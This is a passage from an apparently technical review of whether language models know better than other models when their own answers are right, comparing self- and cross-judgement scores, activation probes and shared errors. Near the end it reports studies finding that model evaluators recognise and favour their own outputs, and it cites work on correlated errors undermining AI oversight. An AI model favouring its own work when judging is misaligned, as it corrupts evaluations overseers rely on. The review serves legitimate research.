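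That gap doesn't yet show privileged self-knowledge, because each model had trained only on its own successes and failures. Another model given A's record might have predicted A just as well.

To deal with this, Kadavath and colleagues trained copies of both models on A's record and other copies of both on B's record, then tested each copy on predicting the model whose record it had seen. Copies of A and B predicted A's correctness about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.8633 and 0.8631. Copies of B predicted B's correctness better than copies of A did, with AUROCs of 0.8717 and 0.8460. They called these results "mixed but encouraging", because only B predicted itself better than the other model did.

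The self-advantage contrast gives a slightly different reading:

self-advantage = ½ × [(0.8633 − 0.8631) + (0.8717 − 0.8460)]

= ½ × (0.0002 + 0.0257) = +0.013

We would see these scores if B were a better judge than A by about 0.013 and each model had an advantage of 0.013 when predicting its own correctness. On A's answers, A's self-advantage would cancel B's greater skill, and on B's answers, B's self-advantage would add to it. So the tie on A doesn't show that A lacked self-knowledge. But we can't confirm this explanation with only two models, because B could just as well have had a larger self-advantage than A.

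Kadavath and colleagues give no intervals for these scores either. But the agreement between their result and that of Xiao and colleagues is still some evidence, because the two studies used different models, questions and ways of reading out confidence. If models of this kind have a self-advantage in predicting correctness from the question, about 0.01 is a reasonable guess at its size.

### Could fine-tuning hide a private signal?

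From ten thousand of Llama's marked answers, Qwen can learn which topics Llama tends to get wrong and what its wrong answers look like. If Llama also has some faint internal sign that its recall has failed, that sign would improve its self-judgement only where the record hadn't already revealed the failure. The fine-tuned grids therefore measure what self-access adds to a long record, which may be much less than what a model knows about itself before fine-tuning.

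Fine-tuning might also damage the signal. The judge is no longer quite the model that wrote the answers, and training rewards it for using any cue that predicts the marks, whether or not the cue is private. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, found a related problem when they trained models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models got better at predicting the behaviour they had trained on, but that behaviour changed, so the predictions partly described the models as they were before training. Xiao and colleagues used fixed answers from the original models, so a judge that changed during training would become more like a different model judging those answers.

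There is some evidence that such drift hurts. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024) added a penalty during fine-tuning that kept a judge's predictions close to those of the original model. This raised average AUROC across six models from 0.702 to 0.716 and cut average calibration error from 0.299 to 0.108. The gain in AUROC is about as large as the self-advantage, but the experiment doesn't show whether a private signal was responsible. The penalty could also have preserved general knowledge, which would help in judging any model's answers.

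Other results suggest that training can bring out self-prediction rather than erase it. In *Looking Inward* (2024), models were initially poor at predicting features of their own responses, such as the second character, but improved on unfamiliar datasets after training on their own behaviour. Llama3-70B also became better at judging its own MMLU answers, with its AUROC rising from 0.584 to 0.788 after training. However, the training record alone could explain that improvement, so the result doesn't show what happened to any private signal.

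Xiao and colleagues recognised the concern and ran a grid of five smaller models without any fine-tuning. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Target | Mistral-7B as judge | Qwen2.5-7B as judge | Llama3.1-8B as judge | Qwen3-8B as judge | Gemma3-4B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.633 | 0.758 | 0.742 | 0.844 | 0.736 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.553 | 0.695 | 0.720 | 0.823 | 0.693 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.532 | 0.679 | 0.717 | 0.819 | 0.678 |
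| Qwen3-8B | 0.506 | 0.710 | 0.716 | 0.794 | 0.633 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.520 | 0.727 | 0.677 | 0.822 | 0.587 |

For each of the five target models, Qwen3-8B was the best judge and Mistral-7B was the worst, even when Mistral judged its own answers. Qwen's lowest score was on its own answers, whereas Mistral scored much higher on its own than on any other model's. At least part of Mistral's gap is due to its answers being easy to judge rather than to self-knowledge, since every other model also scored highest on them.

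The contrasts for the ten pairs of models in this grid average −0.009 and range from −0.069 for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma3-4B to +0.039 for Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B. The average isn't robust, since leaving out Gemma3-4B changes it to +0.010 and leaving out Mistral-7B changes it to −0.027.

Across the five models, one judge's lead over another varies with the target, although the contrast assumes it is constant. Qwen2.5-7B beat Llama3.1-8B by 0.050 on Gemma3-4B's answers and by 0.016 on Mistral-7B's, but lost to it by 0.006 on Qwen3-8B's. Neither model was judging itself, yet the lead moved by 0.056, more than the size of nine of the ten contrasts. Variation this large would hide a self-advantage of 0.01. The grid therefore rules out a large and consistent self-advantage in untrained judges, but not the small one for which the fine-tuned grids give weak evidence.

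It is also unclear from the caption whether the judges saw the answers. They seem to have seen them, because untrained Qwen3-8B reached 0.844 on Mistral-7B, higher than any AUROC in the paper from a judge without answers, trained or not. If they did, the slightly negative average is about what one would expect from repeated false beliefs. In a separate untrained grid with only Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, where it is again unclear whether the judges saw answers, the contrast is +0.029. The same pair comes to +0.007 in the larger grid, so how the experimenter asks may matter more than the effect under study.

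### What a yes-or-no question can reach

Untrained Llama3-70B had an AUROC of 0.584, barely better than guessing, but the same model did far better after training. A poor score without training may therefore mean that a model has information about its own success but doesn't connect it well to the word "yes". This weakens the untrained grid as a reply to worries about fine-tuning, because a private signal may never reach the output without training, even if a trained model may rely on the record instead of that signal.

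The prompt refers to the target by name and in the third person, even when the judge is the target. Nothing else indicates that "Llama3-70B" is the model being prompted, so an untrained judge might treat the question as one about a different model. Fine-tuning removes the need to recognise the name, because every training example concerns the same target, but it doesn't teach the judge that the target is itself.

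Withholding the answer creates a further difficulty, because the judge must say "yes" or "no" before it has tried to solve the problem. This may not matter for a question of pure recall, since the model may already have retrieved the answer or failed to. But success on a mathematics problem with a 1,000-token solution may depend on a slip halfway through, which the judge cannot yet detect. A model could therefore be good at noticing its mistakes as it works and still score no better on this test than another model judging it.

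Letting models reason before they judge doesn't clearly fix their weakness at judging themselves. In the large grid from Lu and colleagues, judges that reasoned in writing still gained least from judging their own answers, but they could see the finished answers. None of these studies tested whether reasoning helps a model judge itself more than it helps an outsider judge it when the answer is withheld.

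A probe can also predict correctness from a model's internal state, without asking the model a question. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* compared a small network reading a frozen model's last layer with a fine-tuned model answering a yes-or-no question. On MMLU questions with free-text answers, the fine-tuned model did better. So asking in words is not always worse than using a probe, at least for predicting overall correctness. The comparison didn't test whether asking is worse at picking up the part of the signal that is private to the model.

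The paper found that Mistral 7B, after training, was better at judging LLaMA-2 7B's answers than LLaMA-2 7B was. It took this as a sign that such confidence estimates are probably not specific to the model. But Mistral may just be the better judge, and the comparison in which Gemma3-27B judges Gemma3-4B has the same weakness.

### One average over many subjects

MMLU covers subjects from history to mathematics, and Xiao and colleagues report one score per judge across all of them. A self-advantage limited to some subjects would look smaller in that overall score. Suppose that half the right answers and half the wrong ones come from questions that require recalling a fact. If we pair right and wrong answers at random, both answers will come from recall questions in a quarter of the pairs. If the self-advantage were 0.05 on those pairs and zero on the rest, the overall self-advantage would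 be 0.0125, the same size as the contrast for Qwen and Llama.

Recall may deserve particular attention because whether a model has stored a given fact depends on accidents of its training, while the difficulty of a calculation is more likely to be the same for all models. Kadavath and colleagues used trivia questions, which are nearly all recall, and found no larger advantage than in the MMLU grids, although the two figures are hard to compare because they come from different models. Xiao and colleagues also collected answers to trivia questions, but did not report a grid of self-judgement and cross-judgement for those answers.

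A null result may also arise because a model's behaviour differs little from that of other models. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the reliable variation in a model's behaviour remains after accounting for the average behaviour of other models. For capability, where mostly the same subjects are hard for different models, only about 4% remained, and they caution that failing to find self-knowledge there is not very informative. Their estimate concerns success rates over groups of questions, so it may understate how much models differ on single questions, since two models with the same success rate in chemistry can miss different chemistry questions.

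Ashuach and colleagues replied to Xiao and colleagues on this point, using probes instead of yes-or-no answers. They too found no reliable self-advantage on complete test sets, even for factual questions. When they scored the probes only on questions where the target and the outside model had different results, they found a small self-advantage for factual questions but not for mathematics.

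## Shared training and shared difficulty

Ashuach and colleagues doubted the null result from Xiao and colleagues because models tend to get the same questions right. Developers train models on much of the same public text. Nearly every model learns a fact that appears on thousands of web pages, such as Jefferson's presidency, while most miss a fact that appears on only two. Models also pick up popular misconceptions this way. Some questions would be hard even for models that shared no training text. A twelve-step calculation has more chances for error than a two-step one, and if the answer key is wrong, every correct answer is marked wrong.

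A model can therefore predict well whether another model will answer a question correctly, based on its own difficulty with that question. Suppose an experimenter asks Gemma whether Llama will name the third president correctly. If Gemma recalls the name easily, most models probably do, so "yes" is likely to be correct even if Gemma has no information about Llama.

Shared difficulty can hide real self-knowledge. Llama may have a clear internal sign that its recall succeeded, but if Gemma usually succeeds on the same questions, Gemma's internal sign predicts Llama's success nearly as well. Shared difficulty can also look like self-knowledge, since Llama's activations will predict Llama's success even if they reflect only that a question is obscure.

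In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), activations recorded before a model stated its answer predicted whether the answer would be right. Their advantage over the baseline was about three times as large when the baseline left out question difficulty, but the method of estimation also changed between the two tests, so this is only a rough guide to how much difficulty matters. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) compares correctness probes with information available without internal access, including the text of the answer and the difficulty of the task.

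### How often models fail together

The simplest measure of shared difficulty is the share of questions that two models both get right or both get wrong. High accuracy inflates it, because two models that are each right 90% of the time would match on 82% of questions even if their errors were unrelated (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure called error consistency, which corrects for this:

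error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models are each right 60% of the time, chance agreement is 52%. If they actually agree 80% of the time, their agreement corrected for chance is (0.80 − 0.52) / 0.48, or about 0.58. For two models that are each right 90% of the time, the same 80% would be slightly below the 82% expected by chance.

Error consistency treats any two wrong answers as a match. Goel and colleagues replaced it with a measure that also accounts for whether the models favour the same wrong answer, and applied it to 130 models on two multiple-choice benchmarks. They compared each model with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that mistakes became more alike as accuracy rose. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so they concluded that question difficulty doesn't explain much of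 the trend.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, the rate averaged 60%, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong options. Across 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, it averaged 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. In the 100-question example, the strong and weak models chose the same wrong option on three of the five questions they both missed, which matches the 60% average on the first leaderboard.

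More accurate models chose the same wrong option more often. Kim and colleagues' regression for the first leaderboard predicts that two models of average accuracy from different companies will do so 60% of the time, and two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate about 74% of the time. One reason may be that some wrong options are closer to the right one than others. Kim and colleagues note that better models may prefer these near misses, in which case some of the overlap comes from how people write test questions.

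A judge from a different company may not be independent of the model it judges. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking them. If one judged the other, cross-judgement would be almost the same as self-judgement. Models from the same company can also differ. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), four OpenAI models looked for the step at which an AI agent had gone wrong. The two GPT-6 judges agreed with each other far more than with GPT-5.5 or o3, though some of the disagreement arose because the older models changed their answers between runs.

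Newer models from different companies also share mistakes. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and three Claude models from Anthropic on 46 difficult science questions. For each Claude model, the table covers the questions that both it and GPT-4.1 got wrong.

| Claude model | Both wrong | Same wrong option | Rate | Rate expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
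| Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 | 67% | 31% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 | 71% | 38% |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 | 50% | 27% |

The chance rates account for each model's letter preferences, since two models that both avoid option D will pick the same letter more often by chance. The excess over chance is statistically significant for Haiku and Sonnet but not for Opus. The samples are tiny, and Ding calls the comparison exploratory. All four models got the same six questions wrong, including one where every model chose D and the answer key listed B. That could be a shared misconception or an error in the key.

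High correlations between models' errors can overstate what the models share. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It measured error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, because their errors would depend only on the outcomes. Part of the correlation may reflect how unpredictable the events were, rather than a flaw the models share.

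*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) seems at first to contradict these findings. It examines self-consistent errors, wrong answers that a model repeats with the same meaning in its standard response and in all 15 random samples. Larger models made fewer errors that varied between samples, but not fewer self-consistent errors. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

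The 9.6% and the 60% have different denominators. Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, whereas Tan and colleagues also counted those that Llama, a much larger model, got right. To take invented numbers, suppose Llama was right on 70 of 100 questions in Tan and colleagues' set and gave Qwen's wrong answer on 18 of the other 30, a rate of 60%. If it repeated that answer in every sample for about half of the 18, the result would be about 9 of the 100 questions, close to 9.6%. The two findings are therefore compatible, because models often share a wrong answer when both are wrong, but a stronger model may still not share most of another model's firm false beliefs.

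Self-consistent errors are also hard to detect from a model's activations. Tan and colleagues trained probes on Qwen2.5-14B's activations after it had read a question and its own answer. On science questions, the probes' AUROC was 0.858 for errors that varied between samples and 0.747 for self-consistent ones. More recent models also make such errors. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions and found that 60% of wrong answers stayed the same in at least 80% of a question's variants.

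None of these studies varied the training data while holding everything else fixed, so they give stronger evidence that errors overlap than of why they do. Kim and colleagues found that, on the larger leaderboard, sharing a developer raised the rate of identical errors by about 7 percentage points and sharing an architecture raised it by about 8. Those effects are small compared with the 29-point gap between the average pair of models and random choice. Shared training text and difficulty that any model would face are natural explanations for the rest.

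### Probes on a model's own activations and on a peer's

Ashuach and colleagues presented their test at the Association for Computational Linguistics' annual meeting in July 2026. The main targets were Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and the researchers added the larger Qwen-3-32B in a further analysis. The models answered questions from three factual datasets (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two mathematical ones (MATH and GSM1K). HotpotQA questions normally come with documents, but the researchers left these out so that the models had to answer from memory.

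For each target model, the researchers trained a self-probe on the target's own activations and other probes on the activations of its peers, the other models in the study. The activations came from the last token of the question, before any answer was generated. Every probe learned to predict whether the target would answer correctly. When Llama was the target, for example, the probes on Gemma's and Llama's activations could both learn from Llama's labelled record. The scores below are AUROCs from logistic regression with ten-fold cross-validation, averaged over layers. Small neural networks gave similar results.

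On the complete test sets, the self-probes had no reliable lead. With Qwen-3-32B included, these were the differences between the self-probe and the best peer probe on factual questions:

| Target | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.017 | +0.018 | +0.021 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.002 | 0.000 | −0.012 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.005 | −0.010 | −0.007 |
| Qwen-3-32B | −0.014 | −0.010 | −0.006 |

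Only Gemma's leads were statistically significant. But Gemma's activations also tended to be the best outside source for predicting other models, so they could predict Gemma well because they represent questions well in general. On GSM1K, all four self-probes did slightly worse than the best peer probe.

Although Ashuach and colleagues read these results as showing no self-advantage, the factual figures contain some evidence for one. The best peer probe scores at least as high as any particular peer probe. Half the sum of two models' differences is therefore a minimum for their self-advantage contrast. For Gemma and Llama on TriviaQA,

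self-advantage ≥ ½ × (0.018 + 0.000) = 0.009

The same calculation gives a positive minimum, between 0.0015 and 0.0095, for Gemma paired with each of the other three models on each factual dataset. For pairs without Gemma, the minimum is zero or below, so the calculation doesn't show whether the contrast is positive. These minimums have no confidence intervals, and the nine positive ones are far from independent because the pairs share the same Gemma results. Still, they are compatible with the self-advantage of about 0.01 in the fine-tuned grids, and they don't depend on selecting questions.

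### Questions that only one of two models gets right

The three smaller models agreed on correctness for about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. Ashuach and colleagues argued that this agreement lets a probe on a peer model predict another model's correctness by tracking whether the peer itself would be right. They therefore scored each pair of probes on the disagreement subset, the questions that one of the two models got right and the other got wrong. Depending on the pair, this subset contained 1,588 to 2,320 of 10,000 questions on TriviaQA, but only 142 to 216 of about 1,000 on GSM1K. The probes were still trained on all kinds of questions, not just disagreements.

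In simple cases, selecting only the questions that exactly one model got right removes the effect of shared difficulty entirely. Suppose Llama's odds of being right are always twice Gemma's, and their errors are otherwise unrelated. On an easy question, Llama is right with probability 4/5 and Gemma with probability 2/3. The chance that only Llama is right is 4/5 × 1/3 = 4/15, and the chance that only Gemma is right is 1/5 × 2/3 = 2/15. On a hard question, the models are right with probabilities 1/2 and 1/3, so these chances become 2/6 and 1/6. In both cases, Llama is twice as likely as Gemma to be the one that got it right, so knowing how hard the question is doesn't help predict which model did.

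On these subsets, the self-probes of the three smaller models beat the peer probes in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset, and each difference was statistically significant. When Qwen-3-32B was added as both a target and a peer, 11 of 12 differences favored the self-probes and nine were significant. Two of the smaller models lost significance, both on Mintaka. The significance tests probably overstate the certainty, because they treat the ten cross-validation folds as separate experiments even though any two folds share most of their training questions.

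Ashuach and colleagues describe the advantage as about 5%. That is the share of the distance between the peer's AUROC and a perfect score that the self-probe closes, rather than 5 points of AUROC. With Qwen-3-32B included, the significant differences were 0.015 to 0.034. The two figures together reveal the scores themselves:

peer's AUROC = 1 − (difference / share closed)

For Llama on TriviaQA, the self-probe's AUROC is 0.018 higher than the peer's, which closes 3.5% of the distance between the peer's score and a perfect score of 1. The peer's AUROC is therefore 1 − 0.018/0.035, or about 0.49, and the self-probe's is about 0.50. The table gives the scores calculated this way, with the self-probe's first in each cell. Rounding in the published figures makes the factual scores uncertain by up to about 0.03 and the MATH scores by up to about 0.09.

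| Target | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.57 / 0.55 | 0.53 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.48 | 0.66 / 0.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.53 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.49 | 0.54 / 0.52 | 0.38 / 0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.52 / 0.50 | 0.57 / 0.56 | 0.57 / 0.56 | 0.55 / 0.56 |
| Qwen-3-32B | not recoverable | 0.49 / 0.46 | 0.55 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 0.55 |

On complete factual sets, the same arithmetic gives scores of roughly 0.71 to 0.81, which fits Ashuach and colleagues' remark that scores on the disagreement subsets were much lower. On the TriviaQA disagreement subset, Llama's self-probe was no better than guessing at predicting which questions Llama would get right, and it beat the peer's probe because that probe was slightly worse than guessing.

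A low score doesn't rule out a private signal. A probe trained on all questions relies heavily on difficulty, which within the disagreement subset is mostly noise that obscures any more specific signal. Difficulty also doesn't always cancel out as it does in the example with fixed odds. On MATH, both probes for Llama scored well below 0.5 and both for Gemma scored well above it. The probes probably rated questions by how hard they looked, and among questions that only one model got right, one model must have been more likely than the other to get the harder ones right.

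### When the peer's own success misleads its probe

The disagreement subset has a more serious problem because, by construction, the peer fails on every question there that the target gets right. If a peer's probe predicts the target's success by tracking the peer's own success, it will tend to make wrong predictions on this subset.

Take 100 questions with 80% agreement, with Llama as the target and Gemma as the peer:

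| | Llama right | Llama wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma right | 55 | 10 |
| Gemma wrong | 10 | 25 |

Suppose that Gemma's probe outputs "yes" exactly when Gemma will be right. It correctly predicts whether Llama will be right on 80 of 100 questions, with an AUROC of 0.78 on the full set. On the other 20, the disagreement questions, it is always wrong and its AUROC is zero. A self-probe for Llama that outputs random numbers would have an AUROC of about 0.50 on any set of questions. It would therefore score about 0.28 lower than Gemma's probe on the full set and 0.50 higher on the disagreement questions, despite containing no information about whether Llama will be right.

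The inversion in the real data must be far milder, since the peers' factual scores lie between 0.46 and 0.56. But a slight inversion would be enough to explain the differences, which are only about 0.02.

Ashuach and colleagues say they did not train probes on the subset because a peer's probe could then learn to predict the target's success from the peer's failure. Training on all questions prevents that shortcut, but it teaches the probe to treat the peer's success as evidence that the target will succeed too. The researchers then test the probe on the subset, where the peer's success always means the target failed. Neither procedure tests the peer's probe fairly, because in this subset any information about the peer is also information about the target.

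Disagreement questions are harder than average, so another objection is that self-probes may cope better with unfamiliar conditions of that kind for reasons unrelated to self-knowledge. Ashuach and colleagues reply in their appendix that a general shift should hurt both kinds of probe about equally, whereas the peers' probes got much worse and the self-probes kept a consistent lead. This doesn't answer the inversion objection, because inversion would also hurt the peers' probes more.

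The reply also overstates the asymmetry. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the self-probe fell from about 0.75 on all questions to 0.53 on the disagreement subset, and the best peer's probe fell from about 0.73 to 0.50. Both probes lost most of their ability to predict, and the drops were nearly equal, at about 0.22 and 0.23.

Even so, the results are evidence of model-specific information. Gemma's success can mislead its probe about Llama only if Gemma's activations contain information about that success that Llama's activations lack. When Gemma is the target, that information counts as self-knowledge. So a gap between Llama's self-probe and Gemma's probe suggests that at least one model has a private signal, but it doesn't show which one or how much of the signal is the target's.

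A gap can appear without any private signal. If the target is more often right on the harder questions in a subset, a probe that measures difficulty more accurately will score lower, so the target's self-probe could score higher because it measures difficulty less accurately. This might contribute where both scores are below 0.5, as for Qwen-3-32B on TriviaQA. It is a less plausible explanation for the smaller models, because the gaps favour self-probes for all of them on all three factual datasets.

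### Where the difference appears in the network

Ashuach and colleagues also compared the probes at every fifth layer and the last. On factual questions, the gap on the disagreement subsets was around zero or slightly negative in the early layers. It became reliably positive between about a quarter and two-fifths of the way through the network, and then grew. Gemma's advantage on TriviaQA was 0.081 at the best layer, against an average of 0.034 across layers. Based on the share of the distance closed, the AUROCs at the best layer were about 0.56 for the self-probe and 0.48 for the peer.

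On MATH, there was no consistent gap between self-probes and peers' probes at any depth. On GSM1K, the peers' probes did better at most depths, and at the best layers they led the self-probes of the three smaller models by 0.090 to 0.145. The size of this lead is very uncertain because each pair of those models had fewer than 220 disagreement questions. Still, its direction is hard to reconcile with a simple account in which peers' activations always give their probes misleading signals. On these school mathematics problems, the peers' activations apparently contained useful information about difficulty that outweighed any inversion.

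Ashuach and colleagues suggest that the factual pattern reflects the recall of stored facts, which earlier research places in the middle layers. This is plausible, since models probably differ more in which facts they have stored than in which calculations are hard for them, but the layer results can't show whose recall produces the gap. Gemma's activations become more informative about Gemma as its recall succeeds or fails in the middle layers. That would improve Gemma's self-probe and also make its probe more misleading about Llama on the disagreement subset. Either effect would make the gap grow with depth.

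### How far the nouns alone go

To find out what the probes rely on, Ashuach and colleagues removed nearly everything from the questions except names and nouns. For the question about the third president, the target would read something like "This text discusses president and United States", and a probe on its activations would have to predict whether it had answered the original question correctly. The researchers compared how far above 0.5 the AUROC rose with the stripped text and with the full question:

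| Dataset | Share of the probe's performance kept |
|---|---|
| Mintaka | 53.7% |
| TriviaQA | 75.0% |
| HotpotQA | 73.5% |
| MATH | 75.6% |
| GSM1K | none (AUROC about 0.49) |

For example, a probe that scored 0.76 with full TriviaQA questions would score about 0.70 with the nouns alone. Much of a probe's signal on factual questions therefore seems to come from how familiar the people, places and things are. In MATH, words such as "eigenvalue" indicate an advanced topic, but a noun such as "savings account" in GSM1K doesn't indicate how hard the problem is.

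Familiarity could be shared across models or private to one. Nearly every model was trained on a lot of text about Jefferson, while a minor poet might be familiar to one model and unknown to another. The nouns-only test used each target's own activations and complete test sets, so it can't distinguish shared familiarity from private familiarity. On MATH, the nouns preserved about three-quarters of the probe's performance even though the self-probes had no advantage, which is a reason not to count familiarity as self-knowledge.

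### Comparisons that avoid the inversion

A third model would make a fairer outsider. For example, Qwen's activations could be used to predict Llama's success on the questions where Llama and Gemma disagree. Qwen's answers played no part in selecting those questions, so the selection should not by itself make Qwen tend to succeed where Llama fails. Qwen may still resemble one of the other two more closely, so the test would be worth repeating with several outsiders.

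Another possible outsider is a model that doesn't answer questions and so has no success of its own to track. Ashuach and colleagues included an embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers for tasks such as search. On complete test sets, the self-probes did slightly better than probes on this model for factual questions and no better for mathematics. This is the same division between facts and mathematics as on the disagreement subsets, without the inversion. But the embedding model may represent factual questions less well than a model that has to answer them, so it may not be an equally able outsider.

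One could also add the target's activations to the outsider's probe and see whether its predictions improve. Tan and colleagues did something close to this with the answers shown. They tested probes on Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors in science questions and combined each outsider's score with the score of a probe on Qwen's own activations.

| Outsider | Qwen's own probe | Outsider's probe | Combined |
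|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 0.825 | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Llama3.1-70B | 0.825 | 0.874 | 0.879 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.825 | 0.869 | 0.869 |

Qwen's own activations added 0.005 to the large Llama model's score and nothing to the large Qwen model's, where the best combination gave them no weight. For these stubborn errors, the target's activations added little once a much stronger model had read the answer. The larger gain with the small Llama model is not clear evidence of private information, because combining two noisy estimates of the same thing usually improves on either one. One would need to know how much the activations of some other 7-billion-parameter model would have added.

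The most direct way to remove the effect of difficulty is to compare each model's signal about itself on the same question. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-prediction residuals improve single-pass detection of wrong-object boxes...*, did this with models that locate an object in a photograph by writing the coordinates of a box around it. For each model, they fitted a linear map that predicts the box from the activations just before the model writes it. A large mismatch between the predicted and written boxes suggests an error. The map needs no marked answers because it is fitted to the boxes the model wrote.

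Cui and colleagues then took cases in which one model had found the right object and another had put its box around a different one. The model that made the error had the larger mismatch in 60.8% of these cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Difficulty can't explain this directly, because both models faced the same photograph and description. Inversion can't explain it either, because each signal concerns only the model it comes from. However, a model that makes more errors overall might also have larger mismatches overall, which would raise the figure even if the mismatches carried no information about the particular photograph. They chose this analysis after seeing their data, and found that much of the signal came from the item rather than the model.

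The 60.8% therefore suggests a signal specific to the model, but it doesn't yet show that the signal is privileged. The mismatch depends on the box the model wrote, and an outsider shown the photograph and both boxes might identify the wrong box more than 60.8% of the time.

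## Answer style and recognition of one's own text

An answer gives a judge more information than its claim. Suppose the small model in the Monroe example had written "I believe the third president was James Monroe." Any reader can see that "I believe" suggests doubt. Length and worked steps are also cues to correctness. If this model starts many answers with "I believe" and other models seldom do, the phrase also helps to identify the writer, whether or not the sentence is true. A judge may also respond to how familiar the text is. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and text it wrote consists mostly of words it gave a high probability. Text from a closely related model will often be nearly as familiar.

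Hedged wording, recognition of the author and familiarity with the text can all change how a judge treats its own answers, so a comparison of self-judgement with cross-judgement has to allow for them. None of them amounts to knowledge of one's own reliability. Another model can also read the hedge. Recognising the author indicates how reliable that author usually is, but not whether this particular answer is correct. And a model's confident mistakes may be as familiar to it as its correct answers.

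### What the wording gives an outside judge

Xiao and colleagues measured how much each part of an answer helps a judge. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to judge Llama3.1-8B's answers to MMLU questions. Some copies received only the question, some also received the letter Llama chose, and some received Llama's full response. They trained one set of copies on Llama's labelled record alone and another on the records of eight models, including Llama.

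| What the judge sees | Accuracy, one record | AUROC, one record | Accuracy, eight records | AUROC, eight records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 70.4% | 0.735 | 72.0% | 0.781 |
| Question and answer letter | 74.5% | 0.810 | 78.9% | 0.852 |
| Question and full response | 79.2% | 0.857 | 82.0% | 0.890 |

Adding the answer letter raised AUROC by 0.075 with one record and 0.071 with eight, presumably because the judge could then check the answer against its own knowledge. Adding the rest of the response raised it by another 0.047 and 0.038. Xiao and colleagues attribute this second gain to phrasing, such as the difference between "I believe the answer is 4" and "4". But the full responses often contained working, so the gain could also come from reasoning that the judge could check for mistakes.

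Qwen made all of these gains as an outsider, judging Llama's answers. Llama might still find cues in its own wording that Qwen misses. If so, the self-advantage should grow when judges can read the answers. But in the fine-tuned grids, it fell from slightly above zero to slightly below for both pairs of Qwen and Llama models. Repeated false beliefs also lower the self-advantage, so they could hide a weak private cue, but there is no sign of a strong one.

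The same experiments roughly show how much knowing the author helps the judge. Xiao and colleagues removed the target's name from the prompt when they trained the judge with eight records. They showed this judge only answer letters, because full responses would have let it work out the author from the phrasing. Accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.763, and AUROC fell only from 0.852 to 0.847. With about 3,500 test questions, the drop in accuracy is probably more than sampling noise, but the drop in AUROC could easily be noise.

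So the name improved the yes-or-no verdicts but had little effect on the ranking of answers. We would expect this if the judge mainly used the name to estimate how often the target is right overall, and therefore how readily to say "yes". But a judge that says "yes" too readily should also be worse calibrated, and calibration error stayed at 0.034. Some of the drop may come from ordinary variation between training runs.

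A model that recognised its own text could identify itself as the writer of an unlabelled answer. Based on these figures, that might improve its verdicts a little, but another model would get the same benefit from a label reading "Llama3.1-8B".

### Whether models recognise their own text

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng tested whether GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 could recognize their own summaries of news articles. They showed each model pairs of summaries, one its own and one by another model or a person, and asked which it had written. GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. All three models found human summaries the easiest to tell from their own, and Llama 2 couldn't distinguish its summaries from those of the two GPT models.

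The order of the two summaries also strongly affected the models' choices. Across the recognition and preference questions, GPT-4 reversed its choice in 25% of cases when the order changed, GPT-3.5 in 58% and Llama 2 in 89%. Panickssery and colleagues averaged over both orders to cancel this effect.

Panickssery and colleagues also argued that recognition causes self-preference. After fine-tuning on 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 recognised their own summaries more than 90% of the time, and the versions that recognised themselves better also favoured themselves more. As a check, the researchers fine-tuned other versions on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the length or the number of vowels in two summaries. These versions showed the same relationship between self-recognition and self-preference. The researchers took this to rule out side effects of fine-tuning, but the same result could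 also arise if many kinds of fine-tuning make a model more or less decisive when it chooses between two texts, which would move both scores together.

*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion about recognition after testing ten models of that year, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, in response to prompts for stories, explanations and opinion essays. Each model then read all the texts and said whether it had written each one. Average accuracy was 82.1% on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones. Always answering "no" would have scored 90%, because each model had written only a tenth of the texts.

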